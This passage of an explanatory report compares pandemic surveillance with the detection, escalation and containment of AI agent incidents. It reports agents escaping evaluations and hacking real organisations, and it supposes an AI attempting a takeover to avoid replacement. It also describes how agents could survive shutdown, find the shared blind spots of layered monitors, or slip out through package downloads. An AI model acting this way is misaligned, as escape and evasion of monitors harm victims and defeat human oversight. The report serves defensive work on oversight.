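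Both pandemic scenarios are largely hypothetical. Gopal and colleagues put the annual chance of a natural wildfire pandemic at no more than 0.1%, and know of no natural pathogen that meets their definition of stealth. They consider deliberate release more likely as biotechnology spreads, but think fairly modest investments could protect society against both scenarios. Esvelt's case is therefore for delaying the danger until detection and defence work, and it weakens as they improve.

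Esvelt applied this reasoning to his own research. In 2013 he discovered that the gene-editing tool CRISPR could be used to build a gene drive, which spreads an engineered trait through an entire wild species. He kept the idea private until he was confident that defenders would have the advantage, because the trait takes many generations to spread, sequencing reveals it, and a second gene drive can overwrite it. He recommends that researchers who find a threat stay silent while they develop a countermeasure, if one is feasible, and never disclose the threat if nobody could block it.

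Toner's adaptation buffer relies on similar reasoning, but Esvelt would also restrict research and materials to give defenders more time. Their disagreement depends largely on whether restrictions can last until defences are ready.

### Do smaller failures come first?

The main reply to all three arguments is that smaller, visible failures will come before the dangerous ones. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Irretrievability*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano says Yudkowsky often confuses the claim that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects them to learn a great deal from these.

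An AI might also act too early. A commenter on *A non-review* suggests that a system with only a 10% chance of seizing power might still try, because it expects more powerful AIs to replace it. Gruetzemacher similarly thinks that a system facing replacement might take significant risks. Such an attempt would probably fail and would give people a clear warning.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that disasters may come before superintelligence, but doubt that people will learn the right lesson from them. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they argue that an AI clumsy enough to give a warning would almost certainly be much weaker than a superintelligence. People might then fix the weak system and wrongly conclude that they could control the strong one. They recommend acting on the warnings that already exist. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, which shares their view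 of superintelligence, notes that many people are waiting for more evidence, partly because the harms from current AI are so unlike those that future AI might cause.

The record so far gives some support to each side. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems. People survived these visible failures, and Verma reports that companies quickly tightened their controls. But Gopal and colleagues, who estimate that COVID-19 killed perhaps 20 million people, found that no government had responded with large-scale investment in stopping the spread of the next pandemic.

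Neither record shows whether small failures reliably precede large ones, because an undetected failure doesn't appear in it. Several kinds of evidence would make the reply more convincing:

- Investigators trace serious AI incidents back and find that milder cases with the same cause had usually come to light first.
- The time between the mild cases and the serious one is usually longer than developers need to find and install a repair.
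- Repairs made after small failures continue to work in more capable models, including in situations that those models have no reason to think are tests.
- Researchers deliberately train models to hide bad behaviour, and monitoring teams who don't know which models these are find nearly all of them.

The case for prevention would be especially strong if a search of old logs found serious misconduct that monitors had missed for months, or if a severe incident occurred with no milder case before it. Even a long series of helpful warnings would leave some doubt about whether detection and response would work on a superintelligence, because all of them would come from the period that Yudkowsky and Soares call "Before", when AI cannot yet overpower humanity.

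## The case for detection as one prepared layer among several

Supporters of the middle position want prevention wherever it is feasible, and detection for whatever gets past it. But they count detection as protection only if someone has already authorised and rehearsed a response, because an alarm protects nobody while people are still meeting to decide who may switch off the agent.

Stopping an incident takes several steps, and each one has to succeed. Suppose a company's monitor flags 95% of incidents, staff recognise 90% of those as real, and someone with the power to stop the agent does so in time in 80% of the recognised cases. The company then stops 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68%, of incidents. A monitor that flags 99% would raise the total only to 71%. Drills and standing orders that improve the last step from 80% to 95% would raise it to 81%.

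Robert Saul manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to security incidents. In slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, Saul (2026) lists work that companies should finish before an incident. They should catalogue the accounts and keys their AI system uses, map where its data goes and describe how it fails, including how an attack could pass for normal behaviour. They should also draw up a decision tree for containment, showing what staff can isolate without breaking the service and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. Saul's judgement as a practitioner, which doesn't rest on a measured comparison, is that teams that respond well aren't faster than others, but "did the governance work when it was boring".

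The same idea is US policy. The government's AI Action Plan calls for adding AI to the existing incident response plans of public agencies and companies (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*).

### What the US agencies ask companies to do

The most detailed version of this approach is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies published it after a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, 2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is now the US government's preferred term for AI, and the agencies apply it to today's advanced systems as well as the kind of superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

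| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and install technical controls. 2. Make staff and the organisation ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate the monitors and secure them. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. |
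| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

An agent's significant uninstructed actions count as a control incident only if they also break the operator's limits on the task or undermine human oversight. The limits can be implicit, so an action may count even if the operator never wrote a rule against it. NSA (2026) gives examples such as an agent that bypasses network restrictions or moves sensitive data to an unauthorised system. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or misuses a physical machine also meets the definition, even if no hacking is involved.

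The definition excludes an agent that obeys an attacker, for example by following instructions hidden in a web page. This distinction helps investigators classify the cause, but it is of little use in the first minutes, when staff may know only that an agent is sending files to a strange address. The shutdown therefore has to work whether or not an attacker is directing the agent.

Preparation begins with limits on what an agent can do. Companies should give each agent only the access its task requires, discard computing infrastructure after one use, and restrict communication between agents to intended channels. They should also look for ways an agent could survive a shutdown, such as copying its own weights (the trained parameters) or running a model where nobody is monitoring. These preventive measures also make detection easier. If two agents have no legitimate reason to exchange messages,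 any message between them is suspicious.

The agencies also want a written policy that pairs defined scenarios with responses, and software that enforces it automatically. For example, a company might decide that any connection to an unapproved address ends the session immediately, and that an attempt to copy model weights also disconnects the whole group of machines and alerts a named executive. Managers can then debate the rules before an incident instead of during one. Drills can show whether the disconnection works and whether the executive responds to the alert.

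According to Johnson, the agencies want executives who know the relevant risks to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Requiring an executive's approval for every pause could delay an emergency stop. A company can avoid this delay by letting software or any engineer on duty stop an agent, and requiring an executive's approval only to restart it. Restarts need the stricter rule because a premature restart could repeat the incident, whereas an unnecessary stop usually wastes some computing time.

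Collecting evidence can conflict with shutting down quickly. Switching off a machine may erase the memory that shows what the agent did, but leaving it on gives the agent more time to act. A company can reduce this conflict by sending logs to a separate system throughout the test, but it has to set this up beforehand.

The guidance is mainly about training and evaluation, and Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, is particularly concerned about unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. The agencies say the practices may also suit organisations that deploy agents, and NSA urges every organisation using these systems to adopt them. But some practices don't transfer easily. For example, a hospital that rents an agent over the internet can't guard model weights it doesn't hold. After its May workshop, NIST said the division of responsibility between developers,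 deployers and users still needs clarifying.

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece for TechRadar, Parnes (2026) objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do ask companies to coordinate with affected parties and to open a channel for outsiders to report incidents, but they wrote the practices for the organisation that runs the agent. A victim that finds an agent in its network may not know whose it is or which company to call. Because the guidance is voluntary, the victim also cannot use it to force a company to hand over logs or pay for the damage.

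The objection is stronger if companies often miss their own incidents. Johnson reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. The victim's own security was the only layer left wherever a company didn't notice its agent's escape.

### Deciding in advance when to escalate

An organization can't rehearse a response until it has decided what should trigger it. In a 2025 RAND report, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in companies' safety frameworks. They recommended defined escalation protocols and regular exercises. More than a year later, NIST, NSA and CISA asked companies to set criteria and severity scores for incidents, but listed severity scores among the areas for future work,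 so two companies could still rate the same escape differently.

A test result can trigger a response before any incident has happened. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that China should require such triggers. Under a frontier safety policy, a developer names the dangerous capabilities it will test for, sets thresholds, and commits in advance to safety measures for any model that crosses them. For instance, a voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sets "yellow lines" and "red lines". A model that approaches a yellow line gets extra protection and oversight, and one that crosses a red line can face restrictions on further development or release.

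China's emergency law divides disaster management into four phases: preparation, early warning, rescue, and rebuilding. Zhang and colleagues place frontier safety policies in the first two, and say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. These policies cover what a developer should do when a model becomes dangerous, but not what to do once an agent is inside someone else's network. China's guidelines for responding to generative AI incidents cover all four phases and define four levels of severity. However, Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese regulation so far mainly targets harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes.

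A trigger can also depend on how often warning signs appear. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, researchers adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. They propose watching for seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in behaviour. The warning level depends on where these appear and how serious they are:

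- **Level 0:** Nobody has observed any of the indicators.
- **Level 1:** They appear only in research or controlled evaluations.
- **Level 2:** Isolated incidents occur in real use, or several research findings point to the same indicator.
- **Level 3:** Several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern across different deployments.
- **Level 4:** Incidents are widespread, with signs such as strategic concealment, measurable harm, or three or more indicators in one case.
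- **Level 5:** Control has fundamentally failed, corrective measures don't work, and there is harm at scale.

The escapes of summer 2026 are hard to place on this scale. They began in evaluations, which suggests level 1, but agents hacked real organisations, and measurable harm is a sign of level 4. The Institute for Security and Technology also leaves specific responses to each level for later publications. Until a company or government decides what it will do at each level, a rise from level 2 to level 3 triggers no planned response. Level 5 is too late to start responding, because corrective measures have already failed by then.

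*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes triggers for an international response. Assessors check each incident against eight criteria, including whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm is, and whether containing it requires several countries. They then escalate the incident for international coordination, alert other countries, or discard it because it needs no international response.

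Three kinds of event trigger escalation before anyone has confirmed harm: a model assists with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, someone removes model weights without authorisation, or a developer loses control of a model. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

When Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten incidents and scenarios, they escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI played an identifiable part, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign. The loss-of-control case, in which an autonomous agent misbehaved strategically, led only to an alert. Assessors would evidently still have to judge when misbehaviour becomes loss of control. The same team designed and applied the criteria, so the test doesn't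 show whether different assessors would agree under pressure.

Gomez and colleagues also identify triggers in existing laws that come too late or have thresholds that are too high. Under California's SB 53, the theft of model weights becomes a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The law sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. European rules for financial companies use lower but still measurable thresholds, such as a computer failure that affects more than 100,000 clients or lasts more than 24 hours.

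Assessing incidents one at a time also misses harm that accumulates. At its peak, the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, none of which would count as an emergency alone. Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that share a cause. For harms that never stop, they recommend escalating when the rate or severity changes abnormally, much as banks do with fraud losses. Otherwise, these harms would trigger escalation either constantly or never.

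### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a company's test agents face three layers of protection: restrictions on network access, an automated monitor with a tested shutdown behind it, and the security of any outside system they might attack. Each layer misses 10% of dangerous events. If the misses are independent, all three layers fail together in only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of events, which is why combining mediocre protections is appealing.

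If a single cause disables all three layers in 5% of events, and the layers fail independently in the other 95%, the combined miss rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. The company then misses about 51 events in a thousand instead of one.

If *n* layers each miss a share *q* of ordinary events, and a shared cause disables them all in a share *c* of events, the combined miss rate is *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ. Adding similar layers reduces only the second term, so the total cannot fall below *c*. In the example, a fourth layer that the shared cause also disables would lower the miss rate only from 5.10% to 5.01%. A much weaker fourth layer that missed half of all events, but for unrelated reasons, would lower the rate to about 2.5%.

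Testing each layer separately won't show whether the layers miss the same events. Three layers that each miss 10% of events could together miss 0.1% if their failures are independent, or 10% if they all miss the same ones. To tell the difference, a company has to run the same staged incidents past every layer and count how often all of them fail. If the failures are independent, about one in 1,000 staged incidents should get past all three layers. This test can reveal only the shared causes of failure that the staged incidents happen to trigger.

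An agent may also find the layers' shared weaknesses by searching for them. Random accidents hit a shared weakness only occasionally, but an agent that tries many routes until one works is likely to end up on the route where every layer fails.

A company may tolerate a monitor that misses 5% of test file deletions, because it can restore the files, but not one that misses 5% of irreversible harms. Supporters of layered defenses therefore want prevention for the worst cases, even when they trust their monitors.

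### Which AI safeguards fail together

AI systems that monitor other AI systems are the most obvious candidates. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October 2026 that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models in tests. According to Johnson, Painter said this was because researchers have too much data to sift through. If the monitor and the agent are built on similar models, an argument that misleads one may mislead the other, and a second monitor of the same kind may add little. People who read a random sample of logs would miss most incidents, but for different reasons than AI monitors would, so they could act as the weak but independent fourth layer.

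Outside code can also cause several layers to fail together. Mario Vuksan observes in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026) that nearly all of the year's agent incidents ran through the software supply chain, the outside code and services that programs depend on. If a company blocks most of the internet but lets agents download code packages, an agent can use that route without being blocked, and the monitor may record only an ordinary download.

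Some good security practices create shared weaknesses. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. This makes traffic easier to watch, but a single flaw in the gateway could defeat both the traffic restrictions and the monitoring. Similarly, an agent that steals an administrator's password might be able to turn off both the logs and the shutdown mechanism. Separate passwords and machines would make those failures less likely to happen together.

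The layers may also depend on the same information. Gomez and colleagues trace many missed escalations to missing data or definitions. If nobody records a type of harm, every trigger that relies on those records will miss it.

Finally, the same managers often control the test schedule, the monitoring budget and the decision to stop, so pressure to release a model can weaken all three. The agencies recommend independent outside auditors, who could help if they don't depend on those managers. But Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a small group of research organisations, including METR and Redwood Research. If the same few auditors check every company, they may miss the same problem at each one. A backup that avoids most of these shared causes could be simple, such as a technician allowed to unplug the test machines after a phone call from a victim.

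## Whether surveillance sees the events that matter

A technician can unplug the test machines only if a victim notices the intrusion and calls. Detecting an event requires a signal, meaning some trace that differs from ordinary activity, and an observer with access to the trace and a reason to look at it. Either can be missing. A person who carries a virus without symptoms shows a doctor no sign of it, and a stolen password may leave a clear trace in a server log that nobody reads.

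The three positions differ on what surveillance will catch. If monitoring and response can provide most of the safety needed, serious events should usually leave visible traces while still small, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of untrustworthy AI. People who put prevention first expect surveillance to work well on familiar events and badly on new or hidden ones, which worry them most. Supporters of layered protection expect every detector to have gaps, but in different places, so one detector catches much of what another misses.

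### Most early-warning systems had no known sensitivity

By the early 2000s, fear of bioterrorism and the growth of electronic health records had led to many systems for spotting an attack early. *Systematic Review*, a 2004 study by Dena Bravata and colleagues, looked for evidence that they worked. The team searched 17,510 article citations and 8,088 websites and found 115 surveillance systems, including 9 for syndromic surveillance and 20 that collected data from detectors of biological agents. Evaluators had measured both sensitivity and specificity for only three of the 115. (Specificity is the share of harmless cases that a system correctly leaves unflagged, or one minus the false positive rate.)

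Devices for detecting biological agents had no better record. *Evaluating Detection and Diagnostic Decision Support Systems for Bioterrorism Response* (Bravata, Sundaram and colleagues, 2004) found published evaluations for only 8 of 55 detection systems. It found both sensitivity and specificity for just one, a family of handheld tests whose manufacturer reported a sensitivity of 96% to 99% for cholera. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the FBI and the CDC did their own evaluation of handheld anthrax tests, and the US health department announced that the tests had low sensitivity.

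A system with no published evaluation may still work, and armed forces may have run tests that they never published. But a health department that doesn't know its system's sensitivity can't tell whether a month without alerts means that nothing happened. Health departments were already investing in the new systems when *Syndromic Surveillance and Bioterrorism-related Epidemics* (Buehler, Berkelman and colleagues, 2003) described as unanswered the question of whether they were faster than waiting for a doctor to notice something odd and call.

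### Google Flu Trends missed the outbreak it had not seen before

In November 2008, Google launched Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Its estimates came out one to two weeks before the CDC's figures. Google's engineers started with weekly counts of 50 million common searches, picked about 40 whose rises and falls best matched the CDC's past data, and fitted a model to them.

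Google Flu Trends worked well in ordinary winters. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) compared its estimates with the CDC's figures using correlation, which is 1 when two series rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.91 from 2003 to March 2009, but it fell to 0.29 during the first US wave of a new flu virus, H1N1, from late March to early August 2009.

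People had changed what they searched for. Nearly half of the search volume in the model concerned complications of flu, such as bronchitis and "pnumonia", a common misspelling. In 2009 people searched for these terms less than the model predicted. The virus had also arrived in spring, and people with flu in warm weather may use different words from people with flu in January.

That September, Google released a new model based on about 160 searches, most of them directly about flu and its symptoms. Its correlation for the first wave was 0.95, but the engineers had fitted it to data from that wave. The result shows that people's searches contained a signal of the new flu, but not that anyone could have found it in April, before knowing which searches to count.

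Over the whole pandemic period, from March to December 2009, the original model still had a correlation of 0.91 because the much larger autumn wave dominated the calculation. An evaluator who looked only at that figure would have missed the model's failure in the months when an early warning was most valuable. Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, also left out two weeks of intense news coverage in the spring because searches were erratic.

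Google Flu Trends greatly overestimated flu in the winter of 2012–13 and placed the peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. *Social media*, an article on new tools for outbreak surveillance, links the overestimates to press reports that led people to search for flu, and to the tool's inability to separate flu from illnesses with similar symptoms. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

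This record fits the prediction of people who put prevention first, since the tool did well on familiar winters but failed on the unfamiliar virus. It also gives some support to layered protection, because the CDC's network of doctors recorded the first wave that the search model missed, and so revealed the failure. An AI monitor trained on past misbehaviour could fail in the same way, and its developer would need a separate source to find out.

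### Bird flu spread in cattle for months

In March 2024, the US Department of Agriculture confirmed that dairy cattle had caught H5N1, a bird flu virus that can kill people. Flu viruses accumulate mutations at a fairly steady rate, so geneticists can compare samples from different herds and estimate when the viruses last had a common ancestor. The comparison indicated that H5N1 had been circulating in cattle for months before the department confirmed it.

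Unlike a stealth pathogen, the bird flu virus that spread among dairy cows made them visibly ill. Farmers saw the cows eat less and give less milk, but those signs have many causes and few people expected bird flu in cattle, so they had no reason to order the right test. Genetic analysis could date the start of the outbreak only after someone had thought to look for the virus.

Stored AI logs could have the same limited use. Once engineers know what a new kind of misconduct looks like, they may be able to search old logs to find out when it began. That helps them find the cause and any other victims, but the months of possible warning have already passed.

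### How many people catch a new virus before sewage reveals it

Unlike BioWatch's tests for selected pathogens, Esvelt's proposal to read all the genetic material in wastewater would avoid having to guess what to look for. But a new virus contributes very little of the genetic material in a sewer, so a laboratory may have to read billions of fragments to find a few from the virus.

In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated what share of the genetic fragments sequenced from wastewater would come from a virus if 1% of the population caught it in a week. They combined sequencing data from four earlier studies with estimates of how many local people had each of 11 viruses. For the virus that causes COVID-19, the share ranged from about 4 fragments in 10 billion to about 2 in 10 million, depending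 on the study.

They used these shares to calculate how much sequencing a laboratory would need to collect 100 fragments of the virus, which they treated as detection. The table gives the yearly cost, at a single site, of detecting the virus by the time a given share of the population has caught it.

| Virus and method | Detection by 1% of people | Detection by 0.01% of people |
|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, reading everything | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
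| SARS-CoV-2, reading everything | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| SARS-CoV-2, after enriching the sample for listed viruses | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

In a city of a million people, 1% is 10,000 infections and 0.01% is 100. If infections double every three days, spending more to detect the virus at the lower level gives about 20 days of extra warning. Norovirus is cheaper to detect because it spreads through faeces and is abundant in sewage. Influenza was so scarce that several of the original studies did not detect it.

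Rainwater, the time sewage spends in the pipes and laboratory methods probably all contribute to these wide ranges, but Grimm and colleagues couldn't separate their effects. A city that installed such a system without testing it locally might not know whether it would detect a virus at 100 infections or at tens of thousands. Enrichment, which uses molecular probes to pull out fragments of chosen viruses, makes detection far cheaper. But the probes target known viruses, so enrichment may make unexpected ones harder to find.

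Sampling travellers could detect a virus from abroad earlier. The think tank IFP has proposed that the CDC spend $44 million a year on sequencing nasal swabs from passengers at 20 US airports. It expects this would detect a new respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travellers had caught it. Monitoring wastewater from aircraft at six airports would cost $10 million and detect a virus before 0.04% had caught it. These estimates come from simulations. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic Identification* found in another simulation that swabs would be about twice as sensitive as wastewater, assuming a budget of about $1 million a year and a genetically engineered virus that people shed like SARS-CoV-2.

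Researchers have begun building a network to monitor viruses in wastewater. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples collected over two years from 27 sites in nine states. The sites cover 13 million people, roughly 4% of the US population. The data track the rise and fall of COVID-19, influenza and another common respiratory virus as measured by other methods. But tracking widespread viruses is easier than detecting a new one at 0.01%, and the network could not pick up an outbreak elsewhere until the virus reached a monitored sewer.

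### What a count of AI incidents measures

AI has no equivalent of a sewer that collects traces from everybody. Public knowledge of AI harm comes largely from databases of news reports, and the number of incidents in such a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that reach the database

Suppose people use a system a million times in a year, one use in 10,000 causes harm, and the press reports a tenth of the 100 harms. A database built from press reports gains ten incidents. The next year, use doubles, an improved system causes harm half as often per use, and journalists, now more interested, report a fifth of the harms. The database gains 20 incidents, twice as many as the year before, although the total number of harms is still 100.

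Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these quantities for conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those in which the chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of conversations with harmful responses therefore fell from about 60% to about a third, even though their number rose.

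The news record was very different. The OECD's incident monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but most of the increase reflected the amount of news coverage. After the researchers removed duplicates and articles about chatbots in general, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The estimate of 4 million is rough. It relies on OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and on OpenAI's grading of its own models' answers. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved similarly. When they allowed for the uncertainty, they gave a probability of only 59% to their conclusion that use was growing while harm per conversation fell. A poor answer in a conversation is also a much broader category than an injury that a newspaper would report. Still, nobody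 could have made even this estimate from the news, and it was possible because OpenAI chose to publish figures from its own systems.

News coverage of one kind of incident can also lead to more coverage of it. Abraham and colleagues describe a post on the AI Incident Database's blog which said that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale. The article drew on a database that is itself built from news, and articles of that kind can prompt journalists to look for more cases.

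### Driverless cars as a check on the public record

California offers a rare chance to compare press coverage with a fuller record. Companies that test driverless cars there must report every collision within ten days and their total distance driven each year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which held 75 driverless-car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. In the period covered by both sources, the database listed at most four incidents in any month, while California's record listed up to 22 collisions.

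The researchers sorted each month into one of six phases, running from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They based the phase on how high the count was compared with its average and whether it was rising. They did this separately for the database and the mandatory reports, and the two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months.

Some matches would occur by luck. If each source kept its own mix of phases but the months were in random order, they would still agree 9.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two sources achieve:

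κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so a value of 0.062 means that the database and California's record agreed on the phase only slightly more often than expected by chance.

Much of the disagreement arose because the database had no incidents in 54% of the months, whereas the companies reported at least one collision in every month. In the months when the database did have an incident, the phases matched about a third of the time, compared with about a fifth by chance, so press coverage was a poor guide even then. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because the study reports 85 months but its dates span 74.

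Sorting small counts into six phases is also crude, and could account for some of the mismatch. But the raw monthly numbers were barely related either, with a correlation of 0.12. Allowing for late reporting raised it only to 0.20, which could easily be chance. The researchers also looked for dates when each series shifted to a new level, and the database showed only two of the five shifts in California's record.

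Abraham and colleagues learned more by reading the news reports than by counting them. They could identify Waymo's first reported collision in California in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. Someone who knew the industry could therefore use the database to learn when many more cars had come onto the roads. But the team had already analysed the mandatory reports, so this was not a blind test. And although they could detect changes in the number of cars, they could not tell whether each car had become more or less dangerous.

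Supporters of monitoring can fairly reply that press archives aren't used to stop incidents, and that a company watching its own fleet sees every collision immediately. The comparison tests what the public and most governments can see. Driverless car crashes should be easier for them to notice than most AI harms, because crashes happen on public streets, often in front of witnesses.

### Where nobody is placed to look

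**Open-weight models on private computers.** No developer holds logs of this use, so even its amount is unknown. In a study of deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to use a proxy, the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A bookmark doesn't show how often someone used a program, if at all. After adjusting for this proxy and for public interest in the subject, they dated a lasting rise in deepfake incidents to March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. If the adjustments are sound, anyone monitoring only the raw count would have noticed the rise about a year late.

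**Models used only inside companies.** An unreleased model has no outside users who could complain about it or talk to journalists. The company's staff hold the logs and are best placed to spot misbehaviour by the model, but outsiders learn of it only if the staff recognise it and the company reports it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that even staff may find misbehaviour increasingly difficult to spot in the most advanced models.

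Some harms from AI look like ordinary crime. A person who loses money to a caller with a familiar voice may never learn that software produced it, and the police will record a fraud. Attackers don't declare which tools they used, and failed attempts usually go unreported. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not determine a trend for either. They could classify voice-cloning fraud only by using a weak measure of exposure, because nobody knows how many people criminals have targeted.

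These gaps matter more for some purposes than for others. A bank can block a suspicious transfer without knowing whether AI was involved, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences at the point of attack. But someone has to link a crime to a model before anyone can correct the model, warn its other users or measure whether a new release has made crime easier. The gaps also weaken Toner's adaptation buffer, because a government that can't see when criminals start using a new capability may not know that its time to prepare has run out.

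The three gaps can also overlap. A criminal who uses an open-weight model for fraud leaves no log with a developer and no sign of AI in the police report. Another news database would not reveal such a case, but examining computers seized from fraudsters might.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The California comparison was possible because the law required reports whether or not a journalist was interested. Similar records for other kinds of AI would let researchers check how much the public databases miss, but current laws provide few of them. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's reporting rules and those due in New York from 2027 cover only a few developers and the most serious events, and they don't require publication. Under the European Union's rules, reports go to different authorities that don't have to combine or publish them.

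Incident reports alone would not show how much people use each system. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that this threatens the new reporting laws in Europe and the United States, since a rising count of incidents means little without a measure of use to divide it by. For driverless cars, that measure is miles driven. For chatbots it might be conversations, and for agents it might be completed tasks, but companies would need to count them in the same way. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggests linking incident reports to government registers of AI systems, which record each system's purpose and who is responsible for it. This would at least identify the systems that have no incident reports.

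Researchers can estimate how many incidents went unrecorded by comparing two separate sources. Suppose companies report 100 incidents under a mandatory scheme, a public database lists 40, and 20 appear in both. The database then contains a fifth of the incidents that companies reported. If it also contains a fifth of all incidents, its 40 entries imply a total of 200. The two sources together hold 120 different incidents, so about 80 are in neither. Epidemiologists use this method to estimate cases of disease that no clinic recorded. It assumes that appearing in one source doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. Dramatic incidents tend to appear in both, which makes the estimate too low.

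One way to test surveillance directly is to plant an event and check whether it is detected. Kohle, Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Metagenomic analysis of sewage for surveillance of bacterial pathogens*, flushed 10 trillion harmless bacteria down a toilet in an area of 36,000 people, then spent seven hours sampling the sewage that reached the treatment plant. They repeated the release on a second day. Because they knew what they had released and when, they could measure sensitivity without waiting for an epidemic. An AI company could do the same by having a separate team stage harmless incidents without telling the people monitoring for them.

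Planted events can measure detection only for the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant, so evidence about other kinds would have to come from the mandatory record. The case for relying on detection would be much stronger if that record showed that monitors had usually flagged serious incidents early, including new kinds. If serious incidents kept coming from private computers, unreleased models or crimes that nobody had connected with AI, faster response teams would make little difference, because no one would have alerted them.

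## What false alarms do to a warning system

A warning system can also fail by raising so many false alarms that people stop acting on them. This is hard to avoid when real events are rare, even with an accurate monitor.

### One dangerous session in a million

Suppose a monitor reads a million AI sessions a day, one of which is dangerous. Its sensitivity is 99% and its false positive rate is 0.1%. It will almost certainly flag the dangerous session, but it will also flag 0.1% of the other 999,999, or about 1,000 harmless ones. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real, is therefore

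0.99 / (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%

If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the company needs about 21 people reading alarms for eight hours a day. Each reviewer reads nearly 50 alarms a day and comes across a real one about once every three weeks.

A sensitivity of 100% would barely change these numbers. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million. Tests can hide this problem because evaluators need many dangerous examples to measure sensitivity. If half the sessions in a test are dangerous, 99.9% of this monitor's alarms will be real.

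A second check can help a lot. The odds that a session is dangerous start at 1 to 999,999. An alarm multiplies them by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, 0.99/0.001 = 990, which gives about 1 to 1,010. If a fully independent check with the same rates also flags the session, the odds rise by another factor of 990, to about even.

| Checks that must all flag a session | False alarms per day | Chance of catching the dangerous session | Share of alarms that are real |
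|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% |
| Two | 1 | 98% | 49% |
| Three | 0.001 | 97% | 99.9% |

In practice, checks are rarely independent, particularly when they run on similar AI models. If the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 500 a day remain and only 0.2% of alarms are real.

### Moving the threshold

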